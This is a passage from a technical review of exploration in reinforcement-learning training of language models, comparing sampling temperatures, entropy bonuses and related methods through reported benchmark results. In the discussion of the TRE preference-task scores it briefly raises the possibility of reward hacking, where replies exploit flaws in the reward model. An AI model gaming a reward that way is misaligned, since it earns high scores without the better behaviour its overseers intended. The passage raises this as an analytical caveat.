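Dymetman also found collapse when training a trigram model from the base model under a weak penalty. A trigram model can represent the target exactly, so the bigram model's limits do not fully explain the collapse. Starting instead from a policy already trained under a moderate penalty substantially reduced the collapse, so lowering the penalty in stages may preserve more variety than starting with a weak one. These experiments show how training can make common good answers rare, but they do not test whether it can find a rare behaviour, because the valid sequences were fairly common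 at the start.

### What carries over to large models

In most of these simulations, each token has its own logit in each context, so training on other contexts can't help the model find a correct token that the batch misses. Real models share parameters between contexts. Choshen and colleagues note that real translation training rarely samples the same context more than a handful of times, so much of what a model learns about one context must come from others. The simulated waiting times are therefore probably too long for a behaviour that many prompts call for, such as asking a clarifying question, and more realistic for a solution that works on only one problem.

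Shared parameters can also spread common behaviours, and real models show the same narrowing as the simulations. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) tracked token probabilities by rank during GRPO training and found that the gap between the top token and the lower-ranked ones widened. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the most likely first token of a response became steadily more likely during training, even though the choice of first token had little effect on correctness. In one example, the first tokens ranked 19th and 20th led to the same correct answer as the top two.

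Plyusov and colleagues looked for their group-size pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. They measured pass@256 on maths problems and how much the log-probability changed for a fixed set of correct solutions that the base model rarely produced.

| Group size | Pass@256 | Change in log-probability of rare correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | −0.19 |
| 4 | 71.1% | −0.44 |
| 8 | 64.1% | −0.68 |
| 16 | 67.5% | −0.66 |
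| 32 | 70.1% | −0.52 |

The untrained model had a pass@256 of 70.5%. Training made the rare correct solutions less likely at every group size, and most at 8 and 16, a pattern similar to the simulation's. Plyusov and colleagues caution that the simulation does not predict which group sizes are worst for a language model. The partial recovery at 32 is also little evidence about behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000, because a group of 32 almost never contains it. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) argues that sampling such rare correct responses just by adding rollouts would take an impractical amount of computation, and proposes guiding the model towards different strategies instead.

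## Training runs that vary the sampling temperature

Drawing more rollouts makes rare behaviour more likely to appear in a batch, but each extra rollout takes compute. Raising the sampling temperature can also make rare behaviour more likely, with no extra compute per rollout, although the noise arithmetic suggests that it will spoil some rollouts. Whether the gain outweighs the damage depends partly on what the trainer does with the rollouts sampled at the higher temperature.

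### Which distribution the update trains

When a trainer samples at T = 1.2, the tokens come from the flattened distribution p_T rather than the model's ordinary distribution p. The trainer can use either distribution as the policy in the update.

If the trainer treats p_T as the policy, it divides the logits by T in the update as well as in the sampler. The policy-gradient formula becomes

expected change in z_a = (η/T) · p_T(a) · (r(a) − r̄_T)

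where r̄_T is the average reward at temperature T. In the worked example for temperature, T = 1.2 makes the preferred token 2.7 times as likely, so with the same advantage its logit rises 2.7/1.2, or 2.25, times as fast.

However, training can undo the effect of a higher sampling temperature. If training multiplies every logit by 1.2, sampling at T = 1.2 gives the distribution that the model originally had at T = 1. Training pushes in this direction whenever the added randomness makes rollouts fail. A developer who then uses the model at T = 1 gets a sharper distribution than before training. In the worked example, the preferred token's probability at T = 1 would fall from 0.001 to 0.00027.

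If the trainer keeps p as the policy, the rollouts are off-policy (they come from a different distribution), so an unbiased update has to weight each sample by p/p_T. The preferred token appears 2.7 times as often but has a weight of 0.37, so its expected update is the same as at T = 1, and the only benefit is a shorter wait for the first instance. The weight of a whole reply is the product of its token weights, so a reply that takes the most likely token at 100 successive positions would get a weight of about 2.4 million. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) applies truncated importance sampling to training with a changing temperature. This method caps such weights but introduces some bias.

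Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, trained a small model using a temperature that varied from token to token. Training was more stable and gave better answers when they applied the temperature in both the sampler and the update than when they applied it only in the sampler. The difference was clearest early in training, when gradients were large.

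### One temperature for the whole run

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems at three temperatures. The model had already learned from reasoning text written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. They made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. The table gives temperature-adjusted entropy, measured after dividing the logits by the temperature T. Scores are average percentages of correct answers on two maths competitions and a programming test.

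| Training temperature | Entropy during training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 62.0 | 48.4 | 43.8 |
| 0.6 | from 0.15, stays below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | from 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | from 0.40 to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 45.7 |

The run with the highest temperature, T = 1, began with the most entropy and lost almost half of it. Liu and colleagues conjecture that its early rewards, which were 3–4% lower than at T = 0.85, drove the model to sharpen its logits. This is the kind of undoing described above, and it shows that even the ordinary temperature can be too high for a model that has learned from another model's output.

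Their rule of thumb is to choose a temperature that keeps the adjusted entropy near 0.3. In the run at temperature 1.0, the adjusted entropy also passed through 0.3 as it fell, so the rule is more useful for choosing a starting temperature than for judging a run in progress. The run at 0.85 beat the run at 1.0 by 2.3 points on AIME 2024 but by only 0.1 on AIME 2025.

### Right and wrong samples have opposite effects

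In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature of all rollouts while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Entropy collapsed at both high and low temperatures. They then kept the ordinary batch of 4,096 rollouts and added 64 samples drawn at another temperature, either all correct or all incorrect.

Correct samples drawn at a high temperature raised entropy while the reward stayed competitive, but incorrect ones made entropy fall faster than in plain GRPO. At a low temperature, correct samples worsened the entropy collapse, and incorrect ones raised entropy but quickly ruined the reward.

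A short calculation accounts for all four results. The update on the extra samples ignores the temperature and uses no importance weights. If every sample counts as a success, whichever token it contains, the expected change in a logit is

expected change in z_a = η · (p_T(a) − p(a))

If every sample counts as a success, training pulls the model towards the distribution that produced the samples, which is flatter than the model's own when T is above 1. If every sample counts as a failure, training pushes the model away from that flatter distribution. A group sampled at T above 1 usually contains both successes and failures, so the two effects partly cancel.

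The resulting method adds only correct samples. It draws them at temperatures as high as 1.2 when entropy is below a target and as low as 0.8 when entropy is above it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method averaged 54.8% over seven maths benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for GRPO. Wang and colleagues also report gains of about 2 points on two other models.

Finding rare behaviour can't explain much of this improvement. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears an average of 0.41 times in a batch of 4,096 samples. If a higher temperature made it four times as likely, the 64 extra samples would add 0.026 instances, or about 6%. The pull towards a flatter distribution is a more likely cause, and it also favours noise that leaves the final answer correct.

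### Two temperatures for the same prompt

*TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced Temperature-Grouped Reinforcement Learning, which samples four rollouts per prompt, one at a temperature of T = 0.3 and three at T = 1.2. The trainer computes advantages over all four but updates the model only on the three high-temperature rollouts, treating the T = 1.2 distribution as the policy. If high-temperature rollouts succeed where the low-temperature one fails, the comparison raises their advantages. The method also gives more weight to tokens whose distribution changes most between the two temperatures.

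They trained Qwen3 models on maths problems and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Method | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO at T = 0.3 | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| GRPO at T = 1.2 | 67.0% | 66.2% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus of 0.0001 | 67.8% | – |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus of 0.001 | 66.7% | – |
| TAMPO, which adjusts one temperature during training | 68.0% | – |
| Mixed temperatures | 68.2% | 67.8% |
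| Mixed temperatures with token weighting | 69.4% | 70.2% |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 added only 0.5 and 1.1 points. Mixed temperatures alone did about as well as TAMPO and the weaker entropy bonus, so most of the lead over these alternatives comes from the token weighting. The smaller gaps are uncertain because the standard deviation was 3.8 points when Lin and colleagues repeated the AIME 2024 evaluation of the GRPO-trained 14B model with five random seeds.

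Raising the temperature to 1.2 did not produce more broken replies in these runs. Late in training, 12.4% of the 14B model's replies hit the length limit at T = 1.2, compared with 16.0% at T = 0.3 and 7.2% with the full method. Further runs trained a 4B model at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.6 and scored it by adding its accuracies on two AIME competitions. Its best score within 150 steps was 0.81 at T = 0.8 and between 0.92 and 0.98 at every higher setting. The model learned fastest at T = 1.2. It reached its highest peak at T = 1.6 but took twice as many steps to get there. Such a wide range may have worked because the model could compensate for a higher temperature by sharpening its logits.

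The mixed group helps little when successes are very rare. If one hot rollout succeeds and the other three fail, the successful rollout's advantage is 1.73, the same as in an ordinary group of four. The trainer also samples a quarter of its rollouts at T = 0.3, where an unlikely behaviour practically never appears.

### Rescued prompts, lost prompts and malformed rollouts

Average accuracy is a poor measure of exploration. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, August 2026) tests exploration more directly by counting successes among the rollouts during training.

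They compared each method with plain GRPO, prompt by prompt. A method rescues a prompt if it produces at least one correct rollout where GRPO produces none, and loses a prompt if only GRPO produces a correct rollout. A group of rollouts that all receive zero reward provides no gradient, so rescuing a prompt can provide one where GRPO had none. They also compared the numbers of incorrect and malformed rollouts. A malformed rollout contains no answer that the checker can extract, often because the model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit.

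Better exploration shows up as an excess of rescues over losses, because chance alone produces both. If two identical models each solve a certain problem in 1% of rollouts, each has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts. The first model therefore succeeds where the second fails about 13% of the time, which counts as a rescue, and the reverse, a loss, is equally likely.

The two models, Olmo-3 and Qwen2.5-Math, each had 7 billion parameters and had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Plain GRPO sampled 16 rollouts per prompt at T = 1, with at most 4,096 tokens each. The heated version followed a rule from an earlier recipe called Polaris and raised T to 1.4 once entropy had fallen to 85% of its original value. With thresholds of 75% or 50%, the switch either came too late for training to recover or never happened.

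On Olmo-3, the higher temperature lost significantly more prompts than it rescued, and the gap widened during training. It also consistently produced more malformed rollouts. With an entropy bonus, the rollouts were well formed, but more of them were wrong. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, with standard errors of about 0.5 points for Olmo-3 and 0.35 for Qwen2.5-Math.

| Method | Olmo-3 | Qwen2.5-Math |
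|---|---|---|
| GRPO at T = 1.0 | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| Temperature raised to 1.4 | 41.5% | 45.8% |
| Entropy bonus of 0.001 | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| Noise in the parameters (C3PO) | 44.0% | 46.9% |

The same change in temperature thus cost Olmo-3 about 1.5 points and made no clear difference to Qwen2.5-Math.

This is the best evidence so far against raising the temperature of whole rollouts to 1.4, but it has limits. After the switch, the heated run and the GRPO run train different models, so a lost prompt may reflect worse learning as well as worse sampling. The widening gap fits that reading. The counts are also insensitive to very rare behaviour. If a solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 became four times as likely, it would still appear in only 0.64% of groups of 16. Nearly all the rescues and losses come from problems with success rates of 1% or more.

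C3PO, the most successful method in the study, explores by adding random noise to the model's parameters instead of raising the temperature. For each batch, the trainer makes four slightly altered copies of the model this way, and each copy writes four of the 16 rollouts. On Olmo-3, C3PO kept rescuing more prompts than it lost throughout training, and it produced fewer malformed and incorrect rollouts than GRPO.

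Venkatkrishna and colleagues point out that adding noise to a model's parameters, unlike raising the temperature, can make an unlikely token more likely than the alternatives. A high temperature also adds new randomness at every token, while a model with altered parameters stays the same for the whole rollout, so its departures from the usual answer can be consistent with one another.

Too much parameter noise can also make training collapse. On Olmo-3, C3PO's noise started with a standard deviation of about 0.001 per parameter, and roughly three times as much caused complete collapse. Training with noise of the same overall size that did not adapt to individual parameters scored 42.1%, below GRPO. The full method beat GRPO on Olmo-3 by an average of 0.9 points over three random seeds. Entropy fell quickly on that model even as C3PO rescued prompts, so a falling entropy curve does not rule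 out successful exploration.

### Heating only some of the tokens

If most of the harm comes from taking a risk at every token, it might be better to raise the temperature for only a few. The early tokens are natural candidates. Yang shows that the average entropy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct falls over the course of a reply, and reports that starting each reply at a high temperature and then lowering it improves RLVR training. *Let it Calm* uses the same approach.

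Zhuang and colleagues instead choose tokens by entropy. At each position, the sampler compares the model's entropy with that of recent tokens, and uses a high temperature if it ranks near the top and a low one otherwise. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DAPO. Average accuracy and pass@256 on the two AIME competitions were:

| Training | AIME 2024 average | AIME 2024 pass@256 | AIME 2025 average | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
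|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 56.0% | 5.8% | 44.4% |
| T = 1.0 throughout | 18.0% | 54.8% | 9.9% | 51.7% |
| T = 1.2 throughout | 17.5% | 57.4% | 10.6% | 53.3% |
| Heat at high-entropy tokens | 23.5% | 55.4% | 11.5% | 40.5% |

Selective heating gave the best average accuracy, but on AIME 2025 it left pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, lower than before training. Of the 30 problems, the model solved about one fewer than before training, and three or four fewer than with a single temperature throughout. The researchers attribute the low pass@256 to stronger exploration, which spread probability over more solution paths, but that would more naturally raise pass@256 than lower it.

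Entropy also doesn't reliably show where a rare behaviour could begin. If the model gives its usual opening word a probability of 99.9%, entropy there is close to zero, so the sampler keeps the temperature low at the point where a clarifying question would have to start.

Another experiment, on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, used T = 1.2 for the 40% of tokens with the highest entropy and 1.0 for the rest. Test performance dropped sharply after 100 steps, although the training reward looked normal. Adding temperature mixing restored accuracy to its level at T = 1.0 and raised pass@128 above its own level at T = 1.0. A normal training reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still works under the settings people will use.

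### What broken rollouts do to a group

Zhuang and colleagues also tested how high the sampling temperature can go before training suffers. On an easier set of maths problems, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters trained satisfactorily at a single temperature only below about 1.4. They then sampled every prompt at five temperatures, one at 1.0 and the other four between 1.8 and 2.1. Accuracy was about 56%, matching the best single-temperature run. When they raised the four higher temperatures to between 2.8 and 3.1, accuracy was still 51%.

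Most rollouts at T = 3 are presumably gibberish, so this result shows that training tolerates broken rollouts as long as some in each group are intact, but not that the T = 3 rollouts helped. They may even narrow the model's behaviour. If all the rollouts at T = 1 are correct, the group would normally have no gradient, but failures at T = 3 give the correct answers positive advantages, which reinforces what the model already does. This also increases the number of groups with mixed rewards, so someone who tracks only that number would mistake it for better exploration.

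The same team tried raising the temperature gradually. Steps of 0.1 every 50 updates worked about as well as a continuous rise, while steps of 0.05 every 25 updates reduced accuracy. They suggest that each smaller step came before the model had adapted to the previous one. But both stepped schedules raise the temperature at the same average rate, and the continuous rise is smoother than either, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference.

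### Branching instead of heating

Much of the variety that comes from raising the temperature is superficial. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "calculate" instead of "compute" and then continues with the same reasoning. The paper's method builds the group of rollouts as a tree, starting a new branch wherever an alternative token's probability is above a fixed threshold and close enough to that of the top token. After a set number of further tokens, it deletes any branch whose text is still too similar to its parent's. Once the tree has enough branches, the method completes them with ordinary sampling.

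When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, using the tree instead of ordinary rollouts raised the share of problems solved from 65.9% to 70.9%, and success over eight attempts from 73.9% to 77.4%. On DAPO's maths problems, single-attempt accuracy rose from 24.1% to 28.4%, but success over eight attempts rose only from 51.3% to 51.9%. In maths, the model therefore mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve.

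The probability threshold keeps noise out of the branches by excluding improbable tokens, so it also excludes very rare behaviour. No threshold strict enough to be useful would let a preferred token with a probability of 0.001 start a branch when another token has a probability of 0.90. Xing and colleagues' method therefore explores plausible alternatives more thoroughly than raising the temperature does, but a higher temperature at least gives improbable ones a small chance of being sampled.

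### The usable range of temperatures

A temperature of 1.2 caused no problems in most of these maths runs, and problems often began around 1.4. But the model in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* did best below 1, and Qwen3-4B still trained well at 1.6. Even two models of the same size trained on the same data reacted differently to the same switch to 1.4. A temperature that works for one model is therefore only a starting guess for another.

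The limit is so low for reasoning models partly because their replies are long. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of derailing the reply, about a third of 4,096-token replies would be derailed.

Raising the temperature helps if it yields more intact instances of the preferred behaviour per rollout, even if broken rollouts outnumber them. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will be outnumbered even if only 1% of rollouts break. In the worked example, T = 1.4 makes the preferred opening token 4.6 times as likely, so it would yield more intact instances unless it broke more than 78% of the rollouts. Correct solutions to maths problems seldom become so much more likely, because they need the model to choose likely tokens many times in a row. The maths results may therefore underestimate how much a moderately high temperature can help with a short reply that depends on one unusual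 opening, such as a clarifying question.

Before training, a developer can sample at several temperatures and measure the share of broken replies at each. These measurements soon go out of date because training changes how sharp the logits are, which changes the temperature at which replies begin to break.

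## Training runs with an entropy bonus

A developer can raise the sampling temperature during training and lower it afterwards, but an entropy bonus changes the model's parameters, so any noise it makes more likely stays in the model's distribution. The calculation with separate logits suggested that most of the added randomness would go to plausible alternatives, but a real network could also raise entropy by flattening the distribution over the whole vocabulary.

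Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, expect the flattening to dominate. The derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability is −(1 + ln p), which is largest for the least likely tokens. Nearly the whole vocabulary consists of such tokens: on average, fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's 152,064 tokens have a probability above one in a million. However, training adjusts logits rather than probabilities, and the bonus barely moves the logit of any one rare token. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they show where the pressure lies, not what the update does. Still, a bonus with a coefficient of 0.05 did drive the policy to a uniform distribution in training.

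### Leaked probability and the length of a reply

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, explain why such flattening should hurt long replies most. Suppose the bonus moves a total probability of ε to noise tokens at every position, and a single noise token ruins the reply. The share of coherent replies of length n is then

(1 − ε)^n

With ε at 0.001, 97% of 32-token replies stay coherent, compared with 60% of 512-token replies and 0.03% of 8,192-token replies.

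To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, varying both the maximum reply length and the coefficient of the bonus. Mild bonuses, with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001, improved accuracy at the shortest limits (512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown). On MATH, every coefficient reduced accuracy once the limit reached 4,096 tokens. On Countdown, even the mildest bonus no longer helped at 512 tokens. A coefficient of 0.01 lowered Countdown accuracy by 30 points at a limit of 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12% without a bonus to nearly zero.

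This pattern fits the leak argument, but it doesn't measure ε. A bonus can't lower accuracy by more than the model's accuracy without it, and that baseline rose with the length limit. Part of the increase in lost accuracy from 30 to 64 points may therefore reflect the higher baseline rather than accumulating noise. The tests used top-p sampling at 0.7, which removes the least likely tokens, so a small leak could not have directly harmed the test answers. Mild bonuses must have harmed the model during training.

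### Rewarding entropy only among likely tokens

Huang, Lu and colleagues propose Trust Region Entropy (TRE), which rewards entropy only among a set of likely tokens at each position, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. One version, TRE-K, uses the two most likely tokens. The other, TRE-P, uses the smallest set with a combined probability of at least 99%, so it gives no bonus where a single token reaches that threshold.

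They also multiply the smaller entropy by ln(vocabulary size) / ln(set size), so that the maximum bonus is the same as for the full vocabulary. For a set of two tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, this factor is about 17. TRE-K therefore pushes the two most likely tokens towards equal probability about 17 times as hard as an ordinary bonus with the same coefficient.

The table shows results with a coefficient of 0.001. MATH and Countdown scores are percentages of correct answers.

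| Method | MATH, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | Countdown, 1.5B | Countdown, 7B | Preference reward, 1.5B | Preference reward, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.0 | 73.5 | 64.1 | 72.4 | 3.24 | 2.88 |
| PPO with an entropy bonus | 56.6 | 73.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 3.19 | 2.87 |
| TRE-K | 58.3 | 74.3 | 66.3 | 74.8 | 3.82 | 2.97 |
| TRE-P | 58.3 | 74.3 | 67.0 | 75.3 | 3.88 | 3.03 |

The last two columns come from a helpful-and-harmless preference task, in which a reward model scored replies of up to 1,024 tokens. TRE-K and TRE-P raised the smaller model's reward by 0.58 and 0.64, while the best alternative raised it by 0.15. But TRE-P's average of 3.88 is close to 4.0, the top of the reward model's normal range. Training had no KL penalty, and Huang, Lu and colleagues treat the reward as the true objective and do not address reward hacking. The higher score may therefore come from better replies or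 from replies that exploit flaws in the reward model.

The useful variety came mostly from tokens to which the model already gave high probability, so rare tokens can't explain much of the improvement. TRE-K did best with only two tokens, and widening the set to ten lowered the smaller model's Countdown score from 66.3% to 65.0%. Raising TRE-P's threshold from 99% to 99.9% lowered the score from 67.0% to 65.7%.

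### What happened to "wait" and "cost"

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tracked individual tokens during training on maths problems. They chose five words that often begin a new line of reasoning ("but", "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "however") and five tokens they considered irrelevant ("cost", "fine", "balanced", "ere" and "trans"). Whenever the model sampled one of these, they recorded its probability and the entropy at that position.

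Under ordinary GRPO, the low-probability uses of the reasoning words disappeared. After 256 steps of training Qwen3-14B-Base, words such as "wait", which had once started alternative lines of reasoning, appeared mainly as a matter of routine, where the model was already confident that they came next.

An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.002 did not restore the earlier pattern. Some instances of "wait" now appeared at positions with an entropy above 10, equivalent to an even choice among more than 22,000 tokens, so "wait" was probably just another random word there. The bonus also increased the low-probability sampling of the irrelevant tokens, and performance collapsed sooner than without it.

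These lists ignore context. "Cost" is a sensible word in a problem about prices, and "wait" can be an empty habit, as in one sample solution from the researchers' own method that uses it more than twenty times. The comparison is still the most direct evidence on which tokens gain from an entropy bonus, because it tracks particular words and doesn't depend on inferences from accuracy.

### A penalty that protects selected tokens

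Their alternative is Low-probability Regularization (Lp-Reg), which works as follows:

1. At each position, the trainer multiplies the top token's probability by 0.02 and classes every token below the result as noise. This is the min-p rule.
2. It removes the noise tokens and rescales the others to add up to 1, which gives a proxy distribution.
3. It looks for sampled tokens that are among the least likely 1% in the batch (0.5% for the larger model), are not noise, and belong to a rollout with a negative advantage.
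4. At those positions, it subtracts the KL divergence of the proxy from the policy, with a weight of 1, from the training objective.

The divergence becomes very large if the policy's probability for a token in the proxy approaches zero. The penalty is meant to stop training from eliminating "wait" just because the word appeared in some failed solutions.

The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, using each method's best score during training. The runs made either one or eight updates per batch.

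| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update | 57.4% | 48.6% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus, one update | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| Training only on high-entropy tokens, one update | 57.5% | 50.7% |
| Lp-Reg, one update | 60.2% | 52.5% |
| Best other method, eight updates | 57.3% | 51.5% |
| Lp-Reg, eight updates | 57.1% | 50.6% |

Lp-Reg beat the next best method by 2.66 points on the 14B model and kept training stable for 3,000 steps on the 32B model.

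The improvement may not come from protecting rare words, however. With one update per batch, the proxy is the current policy without its noise tokens. If the remaining tokens have a total probability of S, each has a proxy probability of p/S, and the divergence simplifies to

KL(proxy ‖ policy) = Σ (p/S) ln(1/S) = −ln S

The penalty therefore depends only on how much probability the noise tokens hold, and the model can reduce it only by making them less likely. If they hold 3%, removing them would make "wait" about 3% more likely, which protects it little. With eight updates, the proxy comes from the policy that sampled the rollouts, so the penalty can raise the probability of "wait" again after an update has lowered it. Yet that version did slightly worse than the best alternative on both models. Lp-Reg kept the reasoning words more frequent than GRPO did, but suppressing noise may have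 contributed more than direct protection. When the noise filter was removed, entropy exploded and performance collapsed, which fits this reading.

### The narrow range of workable coefficients

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two coefficients for the entropy bonus. At 0.001, training was stable, but the bonus barely affected entropy, which fell early as usual. At 0.005, the bonus was too strong, and entropy exploded by step 40. The model's distribution for the first token of a reply had become nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and its answers were mostly meaningless.

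*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, reports the same two failures and concludes that a fixed bonus has no stable setting. Entropy's tendency to collapse changes during training, so a coefficient that balances it at step 50 may be too weak by step 200 or too strong by step 400. The runs at 0.001 show that stable settings do exist, though they often have little effect.

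Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, also used a fixed bonus for comparison. The table shows how the bonus changed accuracy in these studies, in percentage points.

| Study | Model | Coefficient | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Lu and colleagues, Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.001 | −0.9 |
| Huang, Lu and colleagues, Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.01 | −64.1 |
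| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.001 | +0.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.005 | entropy explosion |
| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.002 | +0.3 |
| Huang, Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 0.002 | −7.0 |
| Huang, Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 0.002 | −25.2 |

An entropy coefficient of 0.002 was harmless in Shen's run but severely harmful in another study. The harmful runs allowed replies of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 3,072 in Shen's. This difference is consistent with the leak argument, but the models and training settings also differed, so reply length may not be the reason.

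Jiang and colleagues' own method, SIREN, adds three restrictions to the bonus. It counts entropy only among the likely tokens at each position, using a top-p cutoff, and only at the positions where this entropy is highest. Instead of rewarding ever more entropy, it then penalises the squared difference between the average entropy and its value at the start of training. The researchers removed these parts in turn and measured accuracy on five maths benchmarks:

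| Version | Majority vote | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.7% | 44.2% |
| Ordinary bonus, 0.001 | 49.2% | 44.5% |
| SIREN | 54.6% | 46.1% |
| Without the top-p cutoff | 49.2% | 43.1% |
| Without the selection of positions | 48.9% | 44.0% |
| Without the entropy target | 44.3% | 30.6% |
| Entropy target only | 52.3% | 43.6% |

The entropy target mattered most. Without it, entropy rose far too high even at a coefficient of 0.0001, although the ordinary bonus had been stable at 0.001. Restricting a bonus to likely tokens is therefore not enough to keep entropy from rising too high. One likely reason is that SIREN averages entropy over only the selected positions, which increases the pressure on each one. Another is that the set of likely tokens grows as the distribution flattens, because more tokens are then needed to reach the same combined probability.

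### Clamped entropy and the number of good actions

Shen explains the weakness of entropy bonuses by the bias they introduce. Consider replies of up to n tokens from a vocabulary of V, with M optimal replies. Shen's bound on the policy's shortfall includes the term

λ · (n ln V − ln M)

where λ is the coefficient. This bias grows with the length of the reply and shrinks only slowly as the number of optimal replies increases. For n = 3,072, V = 100,000, λ = 0.002 and one optimal reply, it is about 71. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the shortfall can't exceed 1, so the bound allows for serious harm but doesn't predict it.

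To illustrate the argument, Shen simulated a single choice among 100,000 actions. Between 1 and 15 of them earned a reward of 1, another 500 earned 0.2, and the rest earned nothing. Training with the ordinary bonus did better than training without one when 10 or 15 actions earned the reward of 1, but not when only 5 or 1 did. A clamped bonus, which counts only the most likely actions, still helped in those cases.

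The bias term can't explain this difference, because it was at most 0.008 with the coefficients in the simulation. Sampling is a more likely explanation. With the starting logits that Shen describes, a good action has an average probability of about 1 in 37,000. In batches of 64 samples, a good action would at first appear about once in 39 batches if there were 15 of them, and about once in 580 if there were only one.

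The simulation also favours the clamp, because good actions start with higher logits than most others. Even so, when there is only one good action, the clamp keeps the 300 most likely actions, and only about 4% of runs start with the good action among them. So the clamped bonus usually can't raise the good action's probability directly at first. Its advantage probably comes from spreading less probability over worthless actions.

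Shen's full method, AEnt, combines the clamp with a coefficient that adjusts during training. The average percentages of correct answers on six maths benchmarks were:

| Model | GRPO | Ordinary bonus | AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.4 | 51.5 | 54.2 |

In these runs, the clamp was much looser than in the simulation. It removed only the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary, which holds almost no probability in a coherent model. The clamped entropy was nearly the same as ordinary entropy, at least at the start, so the results provide little evidence about the benefit of a small set. The adjustable coefficient may not explain the results either, because a fixed one gave similar accuracy in a direct comparison, though with longer replies and unstable entropy.

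### Can a probability threshold separate useful tokens from noise?

All these selective methods rely on the assumption that useful tokens are more probable than noise. Huang, Xu and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that among tokens with probabilities below 0.1, reasoning words were on average more probable than irrelevant tokens throughout training. They accept that a threshold can't separate the two perfectly. In a sample solution, their filter kept "Then" and "Wait" but discarded "We", "also" and "that", which are ordinary words rather than noise.

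Other experiments suggest that thresholds can remove useful tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO but used top-p sampling to keep unlikely tokens out of the rollouts. Performance fell, and it fell further with stricter filtering. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) found that selecting tokens by fixed probability ranges worked less well than using a range that adapts to the entropy at each position, and argues that the fixed ranges discard critical tokens.

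However, successful training rarely relies on very unlikely tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined positions where a trained model's distribution differed strongly from the base model's. At those positions, only about 5% of the new top choices after DAPO training had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none did after training with another recipe, SimpleRL. Unlikely tokens may rarely be useful, or training may sample them too rarely to show whether they are.

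For a preferred behaviour that the model itself considers very unlikely, the assumption fails. In the worked example for temperature, the most likely token has a probability of 0.90 and the one that leads to a clarifying question has 0.001. The methods' settings would select these tokens:

| Method | Plausible alternatives kept (of 20) | Preferred token kept | Noise tokens kept (of 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
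| TRE-K, two tokens | 1 | No | 0 |
| TRE-P, 99% | 19 | No | 0 |
| Lp-Reg, 0.02 of the top probability | 0 | No | 0 |
| AEnt, top 67% of the vocabulary | 20 | Yes | about 67,000 |

Only one of the settings keeps the preferred token, and it also keeps most of the noise that the others remove. Lp-Reg would keep a token with a probability of 0.0001 only if the most likely token at that position had a probability of at most 0.005.

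A much lower threshold might keep the preferred token without admitting much noise. If, as Hu and colleagues found, fewer than five tokens per position on average have a probability above one in a million, a cutoff at that level would still exclude nearly the whole vocabulary. But an entropy bonus would do little for a preferred token with such a low probability, because the bonus's effect on a token's logit shrinks as the token's probability falls.

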